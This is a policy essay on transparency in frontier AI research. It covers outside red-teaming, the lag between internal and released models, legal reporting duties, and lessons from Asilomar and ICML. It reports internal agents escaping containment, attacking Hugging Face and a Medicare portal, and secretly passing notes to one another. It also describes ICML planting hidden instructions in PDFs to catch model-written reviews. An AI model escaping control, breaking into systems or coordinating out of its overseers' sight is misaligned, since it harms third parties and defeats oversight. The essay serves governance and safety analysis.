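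Other parts of AI have no equivalent panel. A group that discovers how to remove the safeguards from every major chatbot would have to contact each developer separately, and one slow company could delay the rest. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. A university consortium could probably run such a centre cheaply. The centre would need security staff, people who can judge social harms as well as software, and an agreement with the main developers about how quickly they will respond.

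### Legal protection for outside testers

People who test a company's model without permission may get into trouble before they have anything to disclose. Terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which a safety test may require, and the company can close the tester's account. In the United States, a tester may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted work.

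In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. The second promise may matter more in daily work, because lawsuits are rare and researchers are more likely to face an automatic ban, like the one OpenAI's systems imposed on the Cornell team studying agents' errors.

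US law gives researchers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law. The department can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also covers only research on security flaws, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure of being protected. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to create an exemption from section 1201 of copyright law for research on bias and other harmful output of AI models, because it found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, not from that section. The office reconsiders exemptions every three years, and its next decision is due in October 2027.

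In 2026, protection for researchers who test AI systems still depends largely on what each company promises. In January HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people who report security holes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its own AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company can't authorise testing of anyone else's systems, and companies that dislike scrutiny can decline to adopt the safe harbour.

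Companies reasonably worry about technical safe harbours because a criminal's prompts can look just like a researcher's. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, so that a company doesn't choose its own examiners. Cryptography may soon be a test case for this idea. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An academic who uses those models to check whether a standard is secure will need a way past the same safeguards.

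## Telling the public what is being built before it is released

Outside testers can examine a model only after its developer lets them use it. By then the developer's own staff have often worked with it for weeks or months, and some models never leave the company. People outside the company therefore tend to learn about a model when it is ready to sell, too late to have a say in whether to build it.

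### Why the news comes at release

A new model is useful to its developer as soon as training ends, because it can write code and run experiments for its successor. Preparing it for customers takes longer. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, lists some of the extra work in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*: filters against misuse, a user interface, arrangements with cloud providers, legal review, and training in skills such as slide design that the company's researchers don't need. Patel expects the delay before release to grow, because the extra work slows a company's own research and because new releases may bring a political reaction if they put people out of work.

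University research usually becomes public earlier than company research, because doctoral students give talks, post preprints and need publications to find jobs. Companies, which now produce the most capable models, gain less from describing unfinished work and may give a rival an advantage by doing so. Even safety researchers at competing companies depend on what the others publish. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents. Cotra works at METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

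Safety reports also tend to appear at launch, because companies' safety policies have centred on testing models before deployment. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), compared this approach to crash tests for cars. The approach makes sense if the main danger is to customers, but a powerful model can harm people who have never used it. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could secretly misuse the model. The model itself could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere during training. METR added that a company can end the danger from public use by taking a model offline, but the danger of theft lasts as long as the company has the weights.

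Telling people early also helps them protect themselves. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards that can produce a realistic photograph of any scene. People who know it exists can be suspicious of photographs, even if they never use the generator.

Models in internal use may also have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the summer's accidents but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that safeguards were off during the tests that led to the break-ins, which is common in such tests and not in itself a sign of carelessness. More usefully, Chan pointed out that the evaluations a company publishes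 at launch may not describe the conditions in which its staff had been using the model.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some employees at both companies think some internal models are too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources said the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it is widening dangerously fast.

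### How far behind the public is

The best public measurement of the delay comes from Anthropic, which gave METR data on its unreleased models between August and October 2026. METR used the data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR relied partly on a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. The newest internal model, which METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6, and the best public model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 174.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese-language news article about the assessment.

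That is a gap of about four points between two models. The average gap over time is often more useful. Brinton calculated it from one of METR's charts in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The chart shows public and internal models on the same timeline and dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. For each day from late February to late September, Brinton subtracted the best public model's score from the best internal model's. The average difference was about 5 points, or 5.4 if the calculation allows for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn a public model called Fable. Both averages are Brinton's own calculations, and the chart depends on scores that Anthropic supplied.

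To convert points into months, one needs to know how fast the scores rise. METR found that they rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the gap represents

12 × 5 / 29 ≈ 2.1 months

of progress, and at the older rate

12 × 5 / 15 = 4 months.

The newer rate is the right one for 2026, though METR's confidence interval for it is 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. That puts the gap at about 1.4 to 2.7 months.

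Anthropic now needs two months to improve its models by 5 points. This doesn't measure how long the public waits for a particular model, which the company may never release. METR's appendix lists four unreleased models, one from 2022 and three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

A fixed delay also leaves the public further behind as research speeds up. By the same calculation, two months of progress came to 2.5 points at the old rate and comes to almost 5 at the new one, so a company that always released its models two months after its staff got them would still have nearly doubled its lead over the public.

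The gap could be larger than Brinton's figure suggests. A small team may use a model long before most employees can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies can also run their models with far more computing power than outsiders can afford. But AECI mostly measures well-specified tasks with answers a computer can grade, and a 5-point lead on those may mean less in open-ended research. The figure also covers only one company.

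Even a short gap before release can hide something important. In August, Anthropic suggested that the recent jump in its scores might be a one-off effect of new tools and methods. METR fitted both that explanation and a lasting acceleration to the models up to Mythos 5, then used each to predict the scores of the next four. According to 新智元, the predictions based on a lasting acceleration were off by 1.9 points, and those based on a one-off jump were off by 3.9. Only one of those four models was public. As Mowshowitz notes, someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that scores had jumped once and then continued to rise at the old pace.

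### How long accidents stayed private

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because Hugging Face announced it. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the company disclosed on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. The behaviour that led up to the attack took longer to become public. Gioino reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months.

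Australians waited longer, at least nine weeks, to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The breach happened in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

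The Medicare breach was part of a larger backlog. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Disclosure months later can still help researchers understand the behaviour, but it is much less useful to a company that could have changed its passwords in June had it been told sooner.

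A developer may disclose an accident late because it chose to keep quiet or because it didn't know the accident had happened. Anthropic, for instance, learned of its first break-ins only when it searched its old records. A strict reporting deadline would prevent the first kind of delay but not the second, because developers can't report accidents they haven't discovered. An accident report should therefore give the date of the accident, the date the developer discovered it, and the date it told the people affected. Readers could then tell whether a delay came from poor monitoring or deliberate silence.

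### Who should tell whom

Proposals for closing the gap differ in who speaks, who listens and what they learn.

| Remedy | Who tells whom | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The developer tells everyone | When training or internal use begins | That the model exists, what it can do and which safeguards are on |
| Confidential notice | The developer tells a regulator | At the same points | The same, with technical details |
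| Outside investigation | Investigators tell everyone | After weeks or months of access | The evidence and their conclusions, apart from redactions |
| Reports from the public | Users and victims tell developers and evaluators | When they notice a problem | What the system did |
| Released models only | The developer releases the model to everyone | Before using it for internal AI research | Whatever they can find by using it |

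A developer can't tell the public much at the start of training, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. When staff begin to use the model, the developer could publish a notice that includes test results. METR recommended in 2025 that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, so a careful company would already have these results. METR also wanted companies to publish how they decide whether to train larger models and how they limit the risks of internal use. It wanted them to give whistleblowers much stronger protection too, because without it outsiders have little way of knowing whether a company follows its published policy.

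A regulator can see things that a company would never publish. But the public then has to trust the regulator's competence, and also its motives, as the argument over the NSA and cryptography showed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. More people could then check the regulator and the company, but a leak would also be more likely.

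### Outside investigators who publish their evidence

Cotra thinks the current debate focuses too much on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as possible, an approach she calls evidence transparency.

1. Companies need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Otherwise they can't develop common safety standards.
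2. Publication lets scientists outside the industry take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast.
3. Readers can judge the investigators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will notice.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods, though not the prompts it gave to its AI tools, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR's assessment of Anthropic is much less transparent, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,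 2026), METR still told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

For example, METR estimated that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for believing AI is mainly responsible were removed from the public version. Outsiders can therefore repeat METR's analysis of the benchmark scores, but they have to take its conclusion about AI's role on trust. METR also did not request or receive a chance to try the models itself.

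The investigation was still useful because METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public sentence was defensible but sounded more certain than the company was. The difference matters because a factor of two is part of a threshold at which Anthropic's policy recognises a greater risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

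The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, would go much further. Under its plan, the United States and China would let everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness truly radical. The plan would remove the need for redactions, but it depends on a treaty that doesn't exist, and it would let criminals see everything scientists can see unless the parties withheld some material.

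### Reports from the public

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, said at a Harvard panel that society would probably miss interesting findings if it allowed only 20 organisations to evaluate models (Simon, 2026, *Who's in charge here?*). He wants the public to be able to submit something like a bug report, and companies to have an incentive to respond.

People can't report bugs in a model they have never used, so this remedy mostly helps after release. Before release, it could help people whom an experiment affects by accident. Hugging Face had a security team and a large audience, but a volunteer who maintains a small website and finds strange traffic in its logs has neither, and doesn't know which developer to ask. A shared reporting centre, like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for flaws in released models, could ask every major developer to check its records for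 the relevant dates.

### Allowing only released models in AI research

Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. The public would then see each model before companies used it to help build the next one, and companies would still earn money from it. Brinton does not claim that the rule would slow research enough by itself.

Patel's version adds a waiting period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested barring a company, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days within that period. Companies could add safeguards first, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research so that foreign rivals gained less from it.

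His main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they may also miss it sabotaging the training of the next model. This is persuasive about monitoring but less so about users, because the public includes criminals who will try thousands of prompts to get around a safeguard, whereas a company can choose which employees use a model and record what they do. A model that would be very dangerous in the hands of a hundred million strangers could therefore still be fairly safe for 50 vetted researchers to use.

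The rule could also push companies to release a model early so that the 90 days start sooner. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a new model, since developers save many versions during training and could describe a major advance as a small update. They would need access to internal records to check. A more modest rule would require an independent inspection before internal use and leave release as a separate decision, but the public would then miss most of what Patel and Brinton want it to know.

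### Secrets, security, racing and false alarms

Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. Anthropic's reason is a reasonable one for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding a model's existence, its score or the accidents it has caused, because a rival can't copy a method from any of these. Anthropic seems to accept part of this distinction, since it let METR publish Model 4's score but removed a table predicting the scores of future models.

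Publicity can also attract thieves. METR conceded in 2025 that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection. But a well-funded intelligence agency probably assumes that the leading companies have better models than they sell, and a notice would only confirm that. A company can leave out where it stores the weights and how it protects them, and a regulator could allow a short delay while the company fixes a security weakness.

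Telling the public early could make racing between companies more or less intense. A company that learns it is four points behind may cut its safety testing to catch up, but a company that knows nothing about its rivals may do the same because it assumes it is far behind. Brinton and Patel both think closing the gap between internal and public models would make the race less intense, but neither has shown this with data. Listing safeguards as well as capabilities in a notice would probably help, because companies could then compare something besides speed.

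False alarms are a more serious problem than they look because early information is uncertain. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that this doesn't mean the models improve 12 times faster, since a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for the computers to run them. 新智元 published useful figures but also declared that the pace of Anthropic's progress was completely out of control.

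If early notices regularly cause alarm and nothing follows, people will stop reading them. The best protection is a fixed format in which every developer reports the same tests, gives its estimate as a range and later says whether it was right. But if developers keep quiet, the public may stay calm for too long. Anyone who relied on the public sentence in Anthropic's August report would have underestimated how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

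### What the law requires in December 2026

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) calls for safeguards on risky internal uses of AI as well as on public releases. Existing laws only partly cover internal use, and none of the three main ones requires a company to tell the public that a particular unreleased model exists.

The European Union's AI Act can require the earliest notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may come before training ends. The Commission publishes a list of these models but can protect trade secrets. The developer must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents without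 undue delay. A voluntary code that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

These duties fall on companies that put their models on the European market. An introductory passage of the Act indicates that a model is not on the market if it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model that only helps its researchers, though a regulator could answer that building the next product is essential to selling it.

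The Act's research exemption is more contentious. It covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law does not apply to such tests.

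The Commission can point out that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it gives little protection to later tests of a released model. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run, and a developer's duty to manage systemic risk lasts for that whole life. These arguments are stronger than the claim that an agent attacking a real company is operating in real-world conditions. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of an agent that got out by accident. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, the investigations may produce the first authoritative interpretation of the exemption.

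California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But they don't have to publish a report on a particular model until they deploy it.

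SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A break-in with minor effects, like the one at Medicare, might not qualify. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

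New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws that protect investors can occasionally make companies disclose more than AI laws do. Before selling shares to the public, a company has to describe the important risks to its business. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would have required the company to publish that warning.

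### What academics can do with the access they have

Academics can learn a lot from the public parts of these reports. Brinton estimated the gap using only a chart. A statistician could test how much the answer depends on the scoring method. METR found that its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on what it assumed about the distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An independent group might find a better way to choose between them, or show that the benchmark scores aren't enough to do so.

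Cotra's third argument also depends on academics, because publishing evidence doesn't keep evaluators honest unless somebody checks it. Academics could do some of this checking without access to an unreleased model. A graduate seminar could list the main conclusions of one METR report and record which follow from the published evidence and which depend on redacted material. The same class could compare a company's launch report with its later accident reports to see whether the launch tests resembled the conditions in which the accidents happened.

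Researchers can use open-weight models in place of internal ones to answer questions about a method. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' training makes models safer or merely teaches them to do well on alignment benchmarks. A university group could train an open model on one such benchmark and then test it on similar problems that look different. If the model's good behaviour disappeared, other researchers would have a reason to distrust high scores from the same kind of training, including those of internal models.

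A few academics may get the kind of access METR had, and they should settle the terms before they start. METR's conditions are a sensible minimum. They let the evaluator say that the company redacted something and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. Academics should also ask for sole control over methods and conclusions, and for a date after which the company can no longer delay publication. Those who can't get these terms may still learn something useful from the access, but they shouldn't present the result as an independent evaluation.

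University groups can also close their own, smaller gap. The group with the security agent may have shared it with half the department months before submitting a paper. When other people start using the agent, the group could post a short notice stating what it does, who has access, which outside systems it can reach and whom to contact if it causes trouble. The notice would reveal none of the 40 security holes, and a system administrator who noticed odd traffic from the university would know whom to call.

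## How a good practice becomes a norm

If only one university group posts a notice about its agent, a system administrator elsewhere won't know to look for it. Posting notices becomes a norm once most groups do it, because administrators will then check for them, and a group without one will have to explain itself.

Some norms spread because they benefit the people who follow them. Researchers took up preprints without being required to, because an early preprint attracts readers and establishes credit. Safety practices are harder to spread because they usually require a team to spend time or money or give up a publication, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

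### Six steps, and what fails without them

A costly norm typically forms in six steps, though not always in this order:

1. Shared alarm: many researchers come to fear the same thing at about the same time. Without it, a cautious group just looks eccentric and falls behind.
2. A meeting or statement: researchers learn that their colleagues are worried too. Without one, each may keep quiet in the belief that nobody else cares.
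3. A written rule: someone turns the worry into instructions. Without it, everyone who signed the statement can claim to be complying.
4. A gatekeeper: a body that controls something researchers want, such as grants or publication, makes them follow the rule to get it. Without one, only conscientious people comply.
5. Detection: someone can find out who broke the rule. Without it, people who comply start to suspect that others are cheating.
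6. A penalty: breaking the rule costs more than it gains. Without one, a team that gets caught can apologise and do it again.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, banned member states from making biological weapons, but it provided for no inspectors and had no reliable way to detect violations. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs the treaty with a meeting that scientists organised themselves and held a month before it took effect.

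### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected because the virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first, smaller conference in 1973 to Mertz's plan. A cloning experiment by another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then added to the fear and the excitement. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, many of the people doing this work were biochemists, who knew less than microbiologists about handling dangerous organisms. AI researchers who run agents but have no background in computer security are in a similar position.

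In 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to temporarily stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type would create self-copying rings of DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses to self-copying DNA. Some of the people who signed the letter would otherwise have done such experiments.

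In February 1975, scientists, lawyers, physicians and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. They agreed that researchers should build containment into their experiments and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. This let most of the research resume under graded precautions. Those precautions were an early form of biosafety levels, which could serve as a model for experiments with AI agents. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976, and its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee screened proposed experiments. Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose federal funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval.

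The rules also loosened as evidence came in. By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the committee's original task was winding down, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Researchers may accept a strict rule more readily if they know what evidence would justify relaxing it.

This effort succeeded mainly because one funder paid for much of the field and adopted the scientists' rule. AI research doesn't have such a funder. The National Science Foundation could adopt a similar rule for academic computer scientists, but the companies that build frontier models fund their own work. The letter also made a narrow request, and the meeting gave scientists a date on which to reconsider it. Few proposals to slow AI make a narrow request or set a date to reconsider it.

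Another condition was that the rules crossed borders. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both the United States and Western Europe. AI researchers have an advantage here, because the large machine learning conferences already apply one set of rules to authors worldwide.

People still disagree about whether Asilomar deserves its reputation. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, at a fiftieth-anniversary summit in 2025 the historian Luis Campos set out three competing accounts of the meeting, as a model of self-government, a needless disruption of good science, or an elitist exercise that shut other people out. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, leans towards gratitude and notes that engineered microbes now make insulin. *Taking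 responsibility* is more critical, arguing that scientists who govern themselves may keep their autonomy for a while but eventually provoke distrust.

Events soon after the meeting support that criticism. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, then set up a panel of residents to study the question. The panel allowed the work to go ahead with extra precautions. If the scientists had involved residents earlier, they might have avoided the conflict.

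The 2025 summit produced 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology governance. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* says they are available to scholars, policymakers and the public. A funder or regulator will have to adopt them before they can have the force of the 1976 guidelines.

### Flu viruses and software flaws

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers. Leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about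 a year. The US government suspended funding for such work in 2014 and replaced the suspension with case-by-case review in 2017. In May 2025 a presidential order again stopped funding for dangerous experiments until officials could write a new policy.

Despite much alarm and several gatekeepers, the field never settled on a lasting norm. One reason is that the advisory board stepped in only after the viruses had been made and the papers written. Researchers also disagreed about which experiments were dangerous and whether any benefit could justify them. A safe record had reassured people about recombinant DNA, but another year without an accident does little to reassure someone who fears a rare accident that could kill millions. The dispute continues, and Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes such research, has written about it weekly since January 2024 in a series that includes *Spineless.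 Again*.

The missing condition was agreement on what would count as reassuring evidence. AI researchers also lack this agreement for frontier models, because a year without incidents does little to reassure people who expect the danger to come from the next model. They are much closer to agreement on containment, since a team can test whether a sandbox leaks.

In the 1990s many software companies ignored people who reported security flaws or threatened to sue them, and some researchers responded by publishing the full details immediately. Coordinated disclosure gave both sides something they wanted. Companies got time to fix the flaw, and researchers got a date when they could publish it.

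The person who finds the flaw can enforce this bargain alone. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained publicly, and the next month Google began allowing up to 14 extra days when a fix was nearly ready. The norm survived because both sides expected to deal with each other again and the threat to publish was real.

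AI research only partly meets this condition. Outsiders can find a flaw in a released model and threaten to publish it, and the developer can often reduce the danger. But outsiders have no such leverage over unreleased models, and a company can close a tester's account.

### The 2017 principles and the protein designers

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre at Asilomar. They drew up 23 principles, including one for a research culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency". For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) asked researchers and ethicists about this principle. Everyone she interviewed agreed with it, but many doubted that anyone could carry it out.

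Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, conceded that the principles were not legally binding, but he thought the field should establish shared expectations before anyone had a strong incentive to break them. Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University expected the principle to work better in universities than in companies. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, doubted that there was a single AI community to share such a culture. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, liked the sentiment but wanted to know the next step.

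The main problem, as Havens had found, was that the principle gave researchers nothing specific to do, so nobody could show that a laboratory had broken it. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was more hopeful, because AI companies seemed increasingly committed to open publication and scarce researchers could demand it from their employers. He was right about the pressure at the time, but it depended on companies having little to lose from openness, and they published less as their models became more valuable.

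Companies have weakened other promises too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index grades companies on safety, and a bad grade is a mild penalty that the 2017 principles lacked. It has little force with a company that rejects the criteria. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

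Protein designers made more specific commitments in 2024. They use AI to invent proteins for medicines and materials, and the same methods could help someone make a weapon. After a summit at the University of Washington in October 2023, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed the commitments, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They promised to keep their research open to scrutiny, to limit access only when a system posed "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazardous sequences.

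DNA suppliers can help enforce the last promise. A protein design can't harm anyone until a laboratory makes the protein, which usually requires ordering DNA. A supplier that screens its orders can refuse a suspicious one, even if the customer has never heard of the commitments. But some suppliers don't screen, and AI can disguise a dangerous sequence. In 2025 a Microsoft team that included Eric Horvitz, one of the signatories, reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing.

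The other promises depend on the signatories' consciences. They signed as individuals, so their universities don't have to enforce anything. AI research in general has few equivalents of the DNA supplier. Companies that sell access to models or rent out computers come closest, but they can't stop someone from running an open-weight model at home.

### Why ICML could reject 497 papers

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) completed all six steps for a much narrower problem. Some reviewers were pasting papers into language models and submitting the output as their own reviews. Others used the models only to understand difficult passages, and authors disagreed about whether even that was acceptable. The organisers surveyed researchers twice in November 2025 and wrote two rules, which ICML's *LLM Policy* sets out. Policy A banned language models from reviewing, apart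 from incidental use in tools such as spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews.

ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* let authors insist on Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it when reviewing. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so everyone bound by its ban had agreed to it.

The organisers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a language model could read but a person would not normally see. It told the model to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a review is very unlikely to contain the chosen pair by accident. A person checked every match. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of any false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at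 one in 10,000.

They found that 506 people had written 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people who had used language models in more than half of their reviews.

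The true number of breaches was probably higher. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period and easy to defeat, so it mainly caught people who copied the model's output without much thought.

Conferences don't enforce ethics flags anything like as firmly, and authors make no visible change in response to nearly half of them. ICML's account suggests several reasons for the difference:

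- Reviewers had agreed to one specific ban, whereas most authors have agreed only to a broad code of ethics.
- The chairs had to establish only that someone had used a language model. They explicitly declined to judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. An ethics reviewer has to judge how likely a harm is and whether the authors have done enough about it.
- Detection was cheap. A conference can search thousands of reviews for a phrase, but it can't easily find out what an agent did on a laboratory's computers.
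- The breach hurt the conference itself, which depends on trustworthy reviews. Most of the harm from a dangerous paper falls on people outside it.

ICML's penalty wasn't entirely fair, because an author who had followed every rule could lose a paper over a co-author's review. ICML also couldn't apply it to the other 108 offenders, a limit that matters for any gatekeeper. They were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions, so the conference had no paper of theirs to reject on these grounds.

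Firm rules can also pull attention towards offences that are easy to prove. A reviewer may have lost a paper for using a model to write a fair and useful review, while authors who ignored a serious ethical concern kept theirs. Conferences can reduce this imbalance by turning parts of ethics into specific promises, such as "The agent had no connection to the internet during the experiments." That statement is either true or false, whereas "We considered misuse" is too vague to enforce.

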